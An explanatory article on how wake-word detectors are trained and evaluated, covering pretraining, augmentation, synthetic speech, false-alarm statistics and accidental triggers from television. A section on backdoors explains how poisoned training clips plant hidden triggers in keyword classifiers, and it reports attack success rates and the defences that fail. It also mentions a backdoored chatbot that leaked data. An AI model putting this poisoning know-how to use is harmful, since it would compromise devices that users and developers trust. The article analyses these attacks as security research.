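Most of what a detector has to learn can be learned from speech that doesn't contain its wake word. The "k" sound in "Alexa", for example, occurs in thousands of other words, and large collections of transcribed speech contain it in many voices. In pretraining, the network uses such collections to learn to recognise speech sounds in general. Training then continues on recordings of the wake word.

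Panchapagesan and colleagues tested this at Amazon. Their measure of error during training was the cross-entropy loss. For one frame of sound whose correct label is c, it is:

L = −log y(c)

Here y(c) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss over all frames.

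In one approach, researchers first trained a network of the same size as the wake-word network for a full speech recogniser, with senones as its labels. A senone is a short piece of a speech sound in the context of the sounds around it. They then copied the weights of all but the output layer into the wake-word network, added a new output layer and trained the whole network further.

They also tried learning both tasks at the same time. In this arrangement, the network has two output layers, one for the wake word and one for the senones, and the layers below serve both. The loss is a weighted sum:

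L = γ · L(wake word) + (1 − γ) · L(senones)

The senone task makes the shared layers less likely to memorise the particular wake-word recordings, because those layers also have to work for all other speech. The developers remove the senone output after training, so it adds no computation on the device. A γ of 0.9 worked best on larger training sets. On smaller ones, 0.75 worked best in the version where each task also had its own hidden layer, which raised the weight on general speech from 0.1 to 0.25.

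The table gives the area under the error trade-off curve, again in relative units. Lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Area | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word only | 0.239 | |
| Pretrained on senones | 0.199 | 17% |
| Trained jointly on both tasks | 0.202 | 16% |
| Pretrained, then trained jointly | 0.184 | 23% |
| The same, with more weight on wake-word frames | 0.176 | 26% |

If pretraining and joint training helped independently, using both would cut the area by about 30%. The actual reduction was 23%, so the model seems to learn some of the same things from each.

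Pretraining helps more when recordings are few. *Training Keyword Spotters with Limited and Synthesized Speech Data* (2020) compared a network trained from scratch with a small head on top of a frozen speech-embedding network, which Google had trained on audio from YouTube. With all 80,000 Speech Commands clips, the network trained from scratch reached 97.4% accuracy and the head 97.7%. With only 3,220 real clips, or 92 per word, the network trained from scratch reached 88.7% and the head 95.3%. Pretraining removed more than half of the errors with the smaller dataset but only about an eighth with the full one. These accuracies were measured on separate clips and don't show how many false alarms per hour a detector would produce.

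Apple used joint training for a slightly different purpose. Sigtia and colleagues first trained a network to transcribe speech sounds, then collected a much smaller set of recordings that the network found difficult. A second round of training combined transcription of the large set with telling real trigger phrases from similar-sounding speech in the small one. This halved the errors in a range of difficult test conditions without adding parameters. (Retraining on near-miss words works in a similar way.)

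An outsider can do much of this too. Li and colleagues pretrained their copy of the Alexa detector on public collections of speech before adapting it to their own recordings. Pretraining exposes a network to many voices making the sounds in the wake word, but general speech contains few examples of how people say the word to a device. They may call it across a room, clip the last syllable or use a particular intonation.

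### Giving the wake word more weight

Wake words are rare in ordinary sound. A household that says "Alexa" twenty times a day produces about 14 seconds of the word, or one part in 6,000 of the day's sound. Developers use a larger share of wake words in training, but other sounds still dominate, so a network can reach a low total loss while detecting the wake word poorly.

Discarding the extra background sound would restore the balance. Panchapagesan and colleagues prefer to keep it, since nobody knows in advance which parts will be useful. They instead multiply the loss of each frame by a weight that depends on its label:

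L = −w(c) · log y(c)

With joint training, the full loss becomes:

L = −γ · w(c) · log y₁(c) − (1 − γ) · log y₂(s)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs and s is the correct senone. Only the wake-word task has class weights.

The best weight for wake-word frames was 1.5, with other frames weighted at 1. This is a mild correction: if 1% of the frames belonged to the wake word, a weight of 1.5 would raise their share of the total weight to about 1.5%, and an equal share would require a weight of 99. The area under the error curve fell by about 4%, from 0.184 to 0.176. Panchapagesan and colleagues had a fairly balanced training set, but they report large improvements where wake-word recordings were relatively few.

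Weighting might look like another way to lower the detection threshold. For a network with unlimited capacity and data, it would be exactly that. If the true probability of the wake word is q, the weighted loss teaches the network to output:

q′ = w·q / (w·q + 1 − q)

With w = 1.5, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.6. Every score rises, but the order of the scores stays the same, so the trade-off between misses and false alarms does not change. The measured gain must therefore come from the limits of a real network. A small network cannot fit every frame well, and the weights make it use more of its capacity on the frames that matter most.

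Background recordings also differ from wake-word recordings in length and variety. *Wake Word Detection with Alignment-Free Lattice-Free MMI* (2020) describes a detector that had trouble learning when long background recordings were in the same training batch as short wake-word ones. The solution was to cut the background recordings into pieces whose lengths matched those of the wake-word recordings. Neighbouring pieces overlapped by 0.3 seconds so that a word cut off at the end of one might appear whole in the next.

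### Making altered copies

Data augmentation creates new training examples by altering existing recordings. The label stays the same, because "Alexa" with a vacuum cleaner in the background is still "Alexa". *Data Augmentation for Robust Keyword Spotting under Playback Interference* (2018), from Amazon, explains that augmentation helps because a network's performance depends on how closely its training data match the sound it will process in use, including the noise, the speakers and the recording equipment.

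Gao and colleagues had to turn clean speech from a quiet room into something like speech in a household. To add echo, they used room impulse responses. An impulse response is what a microphone in a room would record after one very short click, with all the reflections from the walls and furniture. Applying it to a clean recording adds a delayed and weakened copy of the speech for each reflection:

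x_R(t) = Σₖ r(k) · x(t − k)

Amazon had measured these responses by playing test sounds in real rooms with the devices and loudspeakers in different places. The next step was to mix in household noise n and music or film sound m:

x_A(t) = x(t) + α · n(t) + β · m(t)

The factors α and β set the loudness of the speech and the noise. Gao and colleagues drew the ratio of speech to noise at random for each copy, with a mean of 10 decibels and a standard deviation of 3. At the mean, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and in about two-thirds of the copies it has between 5 and 20 times. Only about 4 copies in 10,000 have noise at least as powerful as the speech. A suppression attack can easily be that loud, but the detector is trained on almost no such examples.

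Researchers expanded 9,487 original recordings into training sets of 50,000 to 500,000. The best set had about 200,000 recordings: 20,000 clean (each original used twice), 60,000 with echo, 60,000 with noise, and 60,000 with both. Larger sets gave worse results, and even the detector trained on the best set performed worse than the production detector.

The remaining gap closed only when they added speech from real users. Amazon had a large collection of recordings from its devices that nobody had transcribed. A speech recogniser transcribed them automatically, and the researchers kept recordings in which it had found the wake word with a confidence above 0.5. They added an equal number containing similar-sounding words. The training loss was the usual one for two classes:

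L = −Σ [ y · log q + (1 − y) · log(1 − q) ]

Here q is the probability the network assigns to the wake word being in a frame, and y is the label, 1 or 0, which now comes from the recogniser instead of a person. In some recordings "Amazon" was in the middle of a sentence, but this made no observable difference to the results.

The table compares false alarms at a 5% miss rate.

| Training data | False alarms compared with the production detector |
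|---|---|
| Clean recordings and altered copies | Up to 9 times as many |
| Automatically transcribed user speech | Up to 5 times as many |
| Both | Up to 2 times as many |
| Both, with people transcribing 50,000 of the user recordings | About the same or slightly fewer |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the last method reduces the collection of wake-word data by 97%, from 375 hours to 10, and transcription by 86%. The 97% counts only newly collected recordings. The method also needed 500,000 recordings of real users, about half of which contained the word "Amazon". A company can find such recordings if people already say the word to its devices or in ordinary speech. It would find hardly any for an invented brand name, and an outsider has no such archive to search. In either case, the realistic starting point is the method in the first row, which produces up to nine times as many false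 alarms.

### One voice in twenty copies

Gao and colleagues note that an augmented set is still limited by the original recordings, including how many speakers they contain. Twenty altered copies of one person's "Alexa" may differ in room or background noise, but they all have the same accent, the same stress on the word and a voice shaped by the same vocal tract.

Changing a recording's volume makes almost no difference once the detector has subtracted its running average. Changing the speed is more useful, because playing a recording faster also raises its pitch and makes the speaker sound like someone with a shorter vocal tract, though the accent and habits of pronunciation stay the same. *Wake Word Detection with Alignment-Free Lattice-Free MMI* reports that speed changes, noise and echo, which together increased the training data sevenfold, helped even though all the original recordings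 came from real, noisy environments.

A simple calculation shows how unequal copies and new speakers are. Suppose a developer wants to estimate some average property of how people say the wake word, using S speakers, R recordings per speaker and C copies of each recording. The variance of the estimate is:

V = σ²(speaker)/S + σ²(recording)/(S·R) + σ²(condition)/(S·R·C)

The three σ² terms measure how much speakers differ, how much one speaker's recordings differ, and how much rooms and noises change the sound. If all three equal 1 and there are ten speakers with ten recordings each, V is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.12 without extra copies. Making twenty copies of each recording lowers V by 8%, to 0.1105, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.11. Using twenty speakers instead, with ten recordings each and no extra copies, halves V to 0.06.

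These numbers are only illustrative, because a neural network does much more than estimate an average, and noise may matter more than accents in a real living room. But they show why companies try to record many people. In Meta's data, a few people had contributed hundreds of recordings and many only a few, so Ribeiro and colleagues limited each speaker to 100 recordings in training and 10 in evaluation to keep any one voice from dominating. They also made five altered copies of each recording.

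### Copies in both the training and test sets

Augmentation can also make a detector seem better than it is. Suppose a developer turns 100 recordings into 2,000 by making twenty versions of each, shuffles them, and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. On average, about 15 of the 19 other versions of each test clip are in the training set, so the detector has been trained on nearly every test clip at a slightly different speed or volume. A program that only stored its training clips and looked up the closest match would do very well on this test and could still fail with a new speaker.

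The developer can prevent this by dividing the original recordings into training and test sets before copying them. Li and colleagues kept all copies of a recording in the same set. But their stated rule does not require each speaker's recordings to stay in one set, and each of their ten speakers had supplied ten recordings. If the recordings were divided at random, nearly every voice in the test set would also be in the training set. The score would then measure how well the detector recognises the wake word in new recordings of familiar speakers, which is easier than recognising it from strangers.

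Keeping training and test speakers separate solves this but leaves few people for testing. With ten speakers, a developer might train on eight and test on two, and a single unusual accent could change the result considerably. Kumar and colleagues had enough data to use recordings from different devices for training, development and evaluation. Since a device usually stays in one household, this largely separates the speakers as well as the rooms and microphones.

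The number of test recordings matters too. For a true miss rate of 5%, the standard error with n independent test recordings is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / n)

If a detector's true miss rate is 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 test recordings, so measured rates between about 1% and 9% would be unsurprising. With 30,000 recordings, the standard error is 0.13 points. A test set with several recordings from each speaker is less informative than these figures suggest, because someone whose accent causes one miss will probably cause others. The problem is worse with altered copies of the same recordings. Testing on 2,000 copies of 100 recordings gives a miss rate that looks precise, but it adds little information about how well the detector will work for new speakers.

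### Learning on the user's device

A device can also collect the missing recordings from its user. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 70 works on learning in very small devices. One example is a device that learns a wake word chosen by its owner. The owner says the word a few times during setup, and the device adapts once and then stays the same.

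Risso, Burrello and Jahier Pagliari (2026), in *OnDA*, used a version that continues to learn from everyday sound. The developers first pretrain a network f on many words and speakers, in this case from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus. The network converts each piece of sound into an embedding. Training uses sets of three recordings, two of the same word (a and b) and one of a different word (n), with the triplet loss:

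L = max( ‖f(a) − f(b)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α, 0 )

The loss is zero once the squared distance to the different word exceeds the squared distance to the matching word by at least the margin α. Suppose α is 0.8 and the squared distances are 0.4 to the matching word and 0.9 to the different one. The loss is then 0.3, and training pushes the different word away. If the matching word stays at 0.4, the loss is zero once the different word's squared distance is 1.2 or more.

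The user then says the new wake word M times, and the device averages the embeddings into a prototype:

p = [ f(x₁) + … + f(x_M) ] / M

From then on, the device labels new sound by its distance d from the prototype. It labels the sound as the wake word if d is at or below a lower threshold γ₊, and as something else if d is at or above a higher threshold γ₋. It discards sound whose distance falls between the two. The network then trains further on the automatically labeled sound, using the same triplet loss.

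In this way a few recordings from setup can grow into a larger set of the owner's voice in the room where the device is used. But the sample is biased, because the device most readily collects examples it already recognises. If the owner mumbles the word and the distance exceeds γ₋, the device labels the recording as something else, and further training may make it miss the next mumbled call too.

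Risso and colleagues mainly measured efficiency. They removed parts of the network on the device, using the collected sound to decide which parts mattered least. On Hey Snips, one resulting network was 9.63 times smaller than a standard one and more accurate at 0.5 false alarms per hour. They timed the training on an embedded computer with a graphics processor, which is far more powerful than the chips usually used for wake-word detection.

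Adaptation can also target the noise in a particular place. *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Robust and Efficient Keyword Spotting* (Dhungana and Salehi, 2026) describes a detector that retrains itself on sounds it classifies with high confidence. It mixes these with stored examples from its original training, because a network that trains only on new data tends to lose accuracy on the old data. Combined with noise removal, the detector reached 99.63% accuracy on clean clips and more than 94% when the noise had ten times the power of the speech. The paper also cites earlier work by Cioflan and colleagues, in which 100 labelled samples and less than 10 kilobytes of working memory recovered up to 14% of the performance lost to noise.

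Pavan and colleagues point out that nobody can validate such a system before it starts operating. A manufacturer can test its detector on the voices of thousands of people before shipping it, but after a month of adaptation each household has a slightly different detector that nobody has tested. An attacker may also be able to exploit the automatic labelling. Someone who can play sound in the room could choose a sound just inside γ₊, which the device would store as an example of the wake word. Repeating this could make the detector accept sounds less and less like the wake word. Risso and colleagues worked with ordinary speech recordings and did not test this attack.

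## Synthetic speech, public recordings and shared models

A developer can now train a detector for a new phrase without recording anyone. A text-to-speech program says the phrase thousands of times in different voices, and public collections supply the speech and noise that the detector should ignore. David Scripka announced his toolkit openWakeWord in *New wakeword library and models*, and reported that detectors trained entirely on synthetic speech performed well on real recordings of "hey mycroft" that he had collected. Amazon researchers studied synthetic speech for new languages and wake words that lack recordings in *Exploring the Application of Synthetic Audio in Training Keyword Spotters*. They used several sources of synthetic voices, including a text-to-speech model with over a million speaker profiles, and improved the area under the error curve by up to 11%.

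### From a typed phrase to a detector

Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation project, uses openWakeWord and outlines how openWakeWord models are trained. The *hey-claude* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, gives the figures for one complete run, in which a developer trained a detector for "hey Claude" on a laptop in about an hour.

Piper, an open-source text-to-speech program, produced the 2,000 wake-word clips for training and 400 for testing, in 11 voices that together cover about 1,030 speakers. Li and colleagues had ten speakers for their copy of the Alexa detector, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because synthetic speakers probably differ from one another less than real people do.

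Text-to-speech programs mispronounce some phrases, so the developer ran every clip through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and discarded those that did not clearly contain "hey Claude". Clips from one voice passed 92% of the time, clips from another passed 8% of the time, and clips from two others never passed. *Wake Words Without Training*, which describes an engine that accepts typed phrases, reports a similar problem in which Whisper transcribed a synthetic "dakota" as "Decoder". The check may also remove accents that real users have. One of the two voices that never passed comes from a collection of English spoken by non-native speakers, and Whisper may have had trouble with the accent.

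Next, the training program alters the clips to imitate different rooms, distances and speaking speeds, and mixes in music, household noise and conversation. Work on speech recognition suggests that simulating room echo is important. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026), a recogniser trained on real speech had a word error rate of 8.68%. The rate was 8.74% after adding an equal amount of untreated synthetic speech, and 8.01% when the added synthetic speech had simulated room echo.

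The detector also needs examples to reject. The "hey Claude" run used 6,000 synthetic clips of near-miss phrases, 1,600 clips of quiet rooms and about 556 hours of other sound. openWakeWord supplies the other sound as ready-made embeddings, so the developer did not have to download or process the recordings.

Near-miss phrases must sound different from the wake word. "Hey clawed" has the same speech sounds as "hey Claude", and including it among the negatives cut the share of test clips the detector accepted from 100% to 40%. The near-miss clips must also use the same voices as the wake-word clips. Otherwise the network can do well on the developer's own clips by telling voices apart instead of words, then fail with real people. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a training set that also contained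 fragments such as "hey d-", left over when a recording cut the wake word in two.

Silence caused the most trouble. An early version of the detector fired about 4,000 times an hour in an empty room, because all its training clips contained audible sound. Earlier tests had missed the problem because their clips were padded with digital zeros, whereas a real microphone always picks up some hiss and hum. Synthetic noise reduced the rate to 90 an hour, but only real-world audio brought it to zero in the developer's test.

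Training adjusts only the head, which in this run took in 16 embeddings of 96 numbers each, or 1,536 numbers. Its first layer has 32 units and so needs about 49,000 weights, which is consistent with the reported file size of about 200 kilobytes. The 50,000 training steps took about 8 minutes without a graphics processor.

A shared pretrained network has to suit the task. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (2026) compared several such networks on the broader problem of deciding whether someone is talking to an assistant, even when they do not repeat its wake word. The model built on a network pretrained to label kinds of sound caught 82% of direct calls, while models built on several of the others caught 99%.

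### Choosing the threshold

The developer then sets the threshold on long recordings without the wake word. LiveKit's *Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a similar toolkit, describes a search over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99:

choose θ to maximise R(θ), subject to F(θ) / T ≤ f

R(θ) is the share of wake words accepted, F(θ) is the number of false alarms in T hours of recordings, and f is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

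The recordings have to be long because false alarms are rare. If a detector raises λ false alarms an hour at random times, the chance of hearing none in T hours is:

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The version of the "hey Claude" detector that woke 90 times an hour had first passed a 30-second test. By this formula, a detector with that rate has a 47% chance of passing a 30-second test, but only a 5% chance of passing a 120-second test. The final version had no false alarms in 180 seconds, which at the 95% confidence level is still consistent with a true rate of up to 60 an hour. Demonstrating a rate below 0.5 an hour would take six hours without a false alarm, and a rate below 0.1 would take thirty. The developer says the detector has not been tested on hours of television or music.

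### A smaller network for cheap devices

openWakeWord's embedding network is too large for the low-power chips in cheap voice devices. These devices therefore send sound to the household's Home Assistant server, which looks for the wake word there. Each additional device adds to the network traffic and the server's workload.

Kevin Ahrendt's microWakeWord avoids this by replacing both parts with one small streaming network, based on Google's Inception design, that runs on the device's own ESP32-S3 chip. Without a large pretrained part, the network has to learn more from the wake-word clips. Home Assistant lists ready-made detectors for "okay nabu", "hey jarvis" and "alexa".

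*SEED*, a post on Home Assistant's forum, describes a way to make those clips from five to nine recordings of one person. A vocoder, a program that takes speech apart and rebuilds it, changes the apparent size of the speaker's vocal tract separately from the pitch. It turns each recording into about 20 versions that differ in voice and speed, about 180 clips in all, which microWakeWord's training program expands to 50,000. The developer reports that the resulting detector has a miss rate of 1.55% at 0.187 false alarms per hour and performs at least as well as an earlier one trained on 314 of his own recordings. He has not yet confirmed that the method works for other people's voices, and the rebuilt voices all keep his accent.

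Some engines skip training for each phrase, but they are considerably less accurate. The one in *Wake Words Without Training* detected a median of 38% of synthetic wake words across ten phrases, with the threshold set to allow no false alarms in about two hours of speech.

### Synthetic clips compared with real ones

*Synth4Kws* measured how far synthetic speech can replace real recordings. The study generated clips of 38,000 English words with 726 synthetic speakers and five speaking styles, trained a small network to decide whether two clips contain the same word, and tested it on real recordings from Speech Commands. The table gives the equal error rate, so lower numbers are better.

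| Real training clips | Synthetic training clips | Synthetic clips per real clip | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 (only 500 words) | – | 34.42% |
| 0 | 380,000 | – | 16.88% |
| 0 | 3.8 million | – | 12.62% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 11.73% |
| 50,000 | 380,000 | 7.6 | 8.68% |
| 50,000 | 1.9 million | 38 | 8.19% |
| 50,000 | 3.8 million | 76 | 8.70% |

Training on 3.8 million synthetic clips gave slightly worse results than training on 50,000 real ones. Combining the two gave much better results than either alone, and most of the improvement came from the first 380,000 synthetic clips. The best mixture had 38 synthetic clips for each real one. The researchers suggest that beyond this ratio the real clips have too little influence, but the difference between 8.19% and 8.70% is small, and they do not report how much results vary between training runs.

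These ratios may not hold for a detector with one fixed phrase, because much of the benefit in this study came from the variety of words. With 100 clips per word, increasing the number of words from 500 to 38,000 reduced the error from 34.42% to 12.62%.

Synthetic speech is more useful when the network has already been trained on general speech. In *Training Keyword Spotters with Limited and Synthesized Speech Data*, a head trained only on synthetic clips was about as accurate as one trained on 50 real recordings per word. Adding synthetic clips raised accuracy by 3 percentage points when there were 5 real recordings per word and by 2.5 points when there were 10. The benefit shrank as the number of real recordings grew.

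A network can also overfit to synthetic voices by learning peculiarities of the text-to-speech program that real speech lacks. *LLM-Synth4KWS* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Google researchers on using adversarial training to reduce this overfitting.

Overfitting is easy to overlook when the test clips are synthetic too. The "hey Claude" detector accepted 90% of test clips made with Piper, but woke for only two of the five macOS voices that the developer tried. Five voices are too few for a reliable estimate, though the drop is large. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) found a similar gap in speech recognition. A recogniser trained on synthetic children's speech had a word error rate of 2.1% on synthetic test clips and 16.4% on real children's speech. Adding real speech to the training data reduced the error rate on real speech to 9.2% but barely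 changed the rate on synthetic clips, which fell to 1.9%.

*Synthetic Twins* (2026) measures a synthetic test set by the number of real recordings that would be equally informative. For Turkish speech recognition, an ordinary synthetic set was as informative as about 10 real recordings. Cloning the voices of real speakers, together with other adjustments, raised this number to between 70 and 122 on one collection and to 54 on another. The paper concludes that synthetic speech can support coarse comparisons between systems, but cannot distinguish systems with similar performance or measure a system's absolute accuracy.

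### LiveKit's test against openWakeWord

LiveKit, a company that makes software for voice agents, released its own toolkit in April 2026. It uses the same frozen embedding network as openWakeWord but a different head. openWakeWord joins the 16 embeddings into one long list and passes it through fully connected layers, which have to learn that the order of the sounds matters. LiveKit's head slides small filters along the 16 embeddings to find local patterns, such as a change of syllable. An attention layer then relates the patterns to one another.

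*Open-source wake word training in a single command* (Pham, 2026) reports 0.08 false alarms per hour for LiveKit's detector and 8.50 for openWakeWord's, with recall of 86% and 69% respectively. LiveKit ran this test itself, on the single phrase "hey livekit". Its description of the software package, *Wake word detection for voice-enabled applications*, includes a third detector that combines openWakeWord's type of head with LiveKit's training method. The false-alarm counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and the stated 25 hours of audio.

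| Detector | Threshold | False firings | False alarms per hour | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openWakeWord | 0.01 | 213 | 8.50 | 68.6% |
| Same type of head, LiveKit's training | 0.01 | 77 | 3.07 | 85.3% |
| LiveKit's head and training | 0.68 | 2 | 0.08 | 86.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement in recall came from the training method, and the new head mainly reduced false alarms. The thresholds differ because no setting brought the first two detectors below the target of 0.1 false alarms per hour. For those two, the program instead used the threshold that best balanced missed wake words against false alarms. The different thresholds do not favour LiveKit's detector, which had both higher recall and fewer false alarms. At equal recall, the gap in false alarms would be at least as large.

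The test material is a bigger concern. According to LiveKit, its own training program generated all the wake-word clips and near-miss phrases, and only about 11 hours of general speech came from elsewhere. The test therefore includes no recordings of real people saying "hey livekit", and it probably favours a detector trained on the same kind of clips. By the standard of *Synthetic Twins*, the test supports the conclusion that LiveKit's detector is better on this phrase, but not the claim that it catches 86% of the times a real person says it.

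The rate of 0.08 per hour is based on two false firings in 25 hours. A detector with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.29 per hour could plausibly produce that count. The 25-hour figure also appears to be too high. It equals 45,084 clips of two seconds each, but the general speech consists of successive windows that advance by only 1.28 seconds. Correcting for this would raise all three rates by about a third.

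The test also scores each clip once, whereas openWakeWord in use makes a decision every 80 milliseconds, or 45,000 an hour, which is about as many as in the whole test. The real false-alarm rate need not be 25 times higher, because neighbouring decisions overlap. However, a test with fixed windows can miss a false alarm that a slightly earlier or later window would have caused. A convincing comparison would run both detectors continuously on long household recordings and use wake words from many real speakers.

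### Tampered recordings and borrowed models

A developer who trains a detector this way depends on many other people for the embedding network, the ready-made negative embeddings, the synthetic voices, and the recordings of rooms and noise. Public speech collections such as Common Voice consist largely of volunteers' recordings. Anyone who can alter some of this material may be able to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger sound is present.

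In the simplest version, an attacker adds a trigger T to some training clips and gives them the label y′ that the attacker wants the detector to output. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

L = Σ ℓ( f(x), y ) + Σ ℓ( f(T(x)), y′ )

The first sum covers the clean clips and the second covers the tampered ones. Training on the clean clips makes the network f work normally, so it passes ordinary tests. The tampered clips have little in common except the trigger and the label, so the network learns to connect the two. In an activation attack, the attacker would add the trigger to background sound and label it as the wake word. In a suppression attack, the attacker would add the trigger to recordings of the wake word and label them as other speech.

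Two papers from July 2026 tested backdoors in networks that classify short recordings of command words. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that changes the speaker's voice for part of the word but leaves the word intact. They assume that the attacker controls both the data and the training, as someone who publishes a finished model would. They planted three triggers at once, altering 300 to 450 of about 65,000 clips (0.5% to 0.7%) for each. The four networks they tested gave the attacker's label to 98.2% to 99.7% of test clips with a trigger. Five older methods already reached success rates of 92% to 99% with only 300 to 600 altered clips.

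The tampered clips in that attack have false labels, which a person can notice by listening. If 0.5% of the clips in a collection are tampered with, a random sample of 500 has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) of containing at least one of them.

*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps every label correct. The researchers slightly altered recordings of one word so that a network's internal features for them resembled those of a different word with the trigger added. A network trained on these recordings tends to mistake the second word for the first when the trigger is present. With 0.8% of the data altered, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time across three keyword datasets and four networks. Accuracy on clean clips fell by less than one percentage point in every case. When the researchers prepared the recordings on a different network from the one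 they attacked, the success rate was 77% to 84%.

Both papers also tested defences.

| Defence | *Pmeta-TLA* | *DRL-CLBA* |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean clips | Success rate stayed above 45% | About 60% on one network and above 65% on another |
| Removing units that clean clips rarely activate | Success and normal accuracy fell together | Success and normal accuracy fell together |
| Mixing each input with other clips and checking for unusually certain outputs | Could not separate triggered clips from clean ones | Could not reliably separate them |
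| Looking for outliers in the network's internal features | Found only slight differences | No result given, although the abstract claims resistance |
| Filtering out some frequencies or adding babble noise | Success rate stayed between 95% and 99% | Not tested |

Further training was the most effective defense that did not ruin the network, but many attacks still worked after it. It would not affect the frozen part of an openWakeWord detector. The ready-made negative embeddings are also hard to inspect because they are lists of numbers that nobody can listen to. A developer who generates the wake-word clips with text-to-speech does not need donated recordings of the phrase, but has to trust the text-to-speech program.

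LiveKit publishes its package with checksums and signed records that link each file to a specific version of the source code. Users can check these to verify that nobody altered a file after LiveKit built it, but not that the data or pretrained networks used with the package were clean.

Neither paper tested its attack over the air. Huang and colleagues gave audio files directly to the networks, so their success rates do not include the effects of loudspeakers, room echo or distance. To use the voice-changing trigger in *Pmeta-TLA*, an attacker would also have to play a prepared recording, because they cannot change part of someone's live speech before it reaches the microphone. *Pmeta-TLA* also cites earlier work with ultrasonic triggers, which it describes as suitable for physical attacks. But a detector that takes 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz,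 so ultrasound would affect it only by producing an audible-frequency signal in the microphone.

The experiments also differ from wake-word detection in that two of the four networks were originally designed for speaker verification, and all four classified separate clips instead of processing a continuous stream. Like any other activation attack, a planted activation trigger would also have to get past score averaging and any later checks.

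Neither paper identifies a wake-word product found to contain a backdoor. The incident *DRL-CLBA* cites involved a chatbot service, where a replaced model leaked information when users entered email-related text. The lack of a known wake-word case is weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoored detector behaves normally in ordinary tests and companies rarely release their weights or training data.

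## Other words and sounds that wake a device

Even a detector without a backdoor wakes to sounds other than its wake word. Audio from a television wakes devices by accident, and an attacker can search for sounds that wake them. Most of these sounds are near-miss words, which are words or phrases close enough to the wake word to trigger the detector.

### Television, news and dinner parties

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers, including four Echo Dots set to different wake words. They put the devices about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof room and attached a light sensor to each device's indicator lamp. They played 13 samples of 24 hours each: five television series, four American newscasts and four collections of recorded speech, one of them made at dinner parties. They played every sample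 twice because the results varied between plays. For each suspected trigger, they replayed ten seconds of sound ten more times. Two people then checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 312 hours of audio | Hours of audio per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 |
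| Echo | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 13.6 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 34.7 |

These counts are totals across all 13 samples. The totals in the paper's text are lower for most devices, apparently because they leave out the dinner parties. The three Chinese speakers and the German one woke only 24 times in total, but all the audio was in English.

In this table, only "Hey Siri" and the Google phrases stayed within a limit of 0.1 false alarms per hour. Even if every trigger worked in only one of the two plays, which would double the hours in the last column, "Cortana", "Alexa", "Computer" and "Amazon" would still exceed the limit.

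Many of the triggers sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Others are names that probably rarely appear in training data, such as "Eddard" from *Game of Thrones*, which woke the device listening for "Echo". The only two triggers that were not speech were a ringing phone in *New Girl*, which woke a device listening for "Amazon", and a car horn in *The Simpsons*, which woke one listening for "Alexa". Six hours of recorded environmental noise woke none of the devices.

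Accidental activations also vary with language. The same episodes of *Modern Family* triggered the wake word "Computer" nine times in English and once in German. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, resembles "Amazon". The Mandarin word for "big brother", dàgē, resembles "Echo". Schönherr and colleagues found no notable difference between male and female voices.

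News coverage often gives the study's total as more than 1,000 triggers, a figure that also appears on Schönherr and colleagues' project page. Of these, 331 came from television and news and 213 from the speech collections. The rest presumably came from the team's other experiments, which used German and Chinese programmes, further speech recordings and synthetic words. According to the summary of the later journal article, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), the published dataset contains more than 350 verified triggers.

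### The same sound does not always work twice

About three-quarters of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of the ten replays. Triggers for the Apple and Microsoft speakers worked less consistently. One cause is that the device cuts the sound into frames at slightly different points each time. This changes the score slightly, enough to change the decision when the score is close to the threshold.

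The method also favours repeatable triggers. If a sound wakes the device with probability p each time, it enters the results only if it works in at least one of the two searches and at least one of the ten replays:

P(found) = [1 − (1 − p)²] · [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰]

This is about 96% for p = 0.8 and about 12% for p = 0.1. The study therefore missed most of the unreliable triggers, and repeatable ones must make up less than three-quarters of all near-miss sounds.

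Researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London ran a similar experiment with seven devices. Their preliminary study used 125 hours of Netflix programmes from 12 series, according to Tech Brew's *Study Shows Frequency of Accidental Smart Speakers Activations* (2020). Digital Trends' *Alexa is listening to your chat more than you think, study suggests* reported up to 19 accidental activations a day, the longest lasting 43 seconds. The devices did not always activate at the same words when the experiment was repeated. The figure of 19 is still widely quoted, but Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) say on the project page for *When Speakers Are All Ears* that results from an improved analysis have superseded the preliminary ones.

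The preliminary figure is at least similar to the worst result from Bochum, where "Cortana" averaged 15 triggers per 24 hours of audio. Apple's HomePod was among the devices that woke most often in the preliminary study, but it woke least often of the English-language speakers in Bochum. The Bochum team discarded any trigger that failed all ten replays, which may have removed more of Apple's triggers because they were hard to repeat. Different software versions could also explain part of the difference.

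### Inside an Echo

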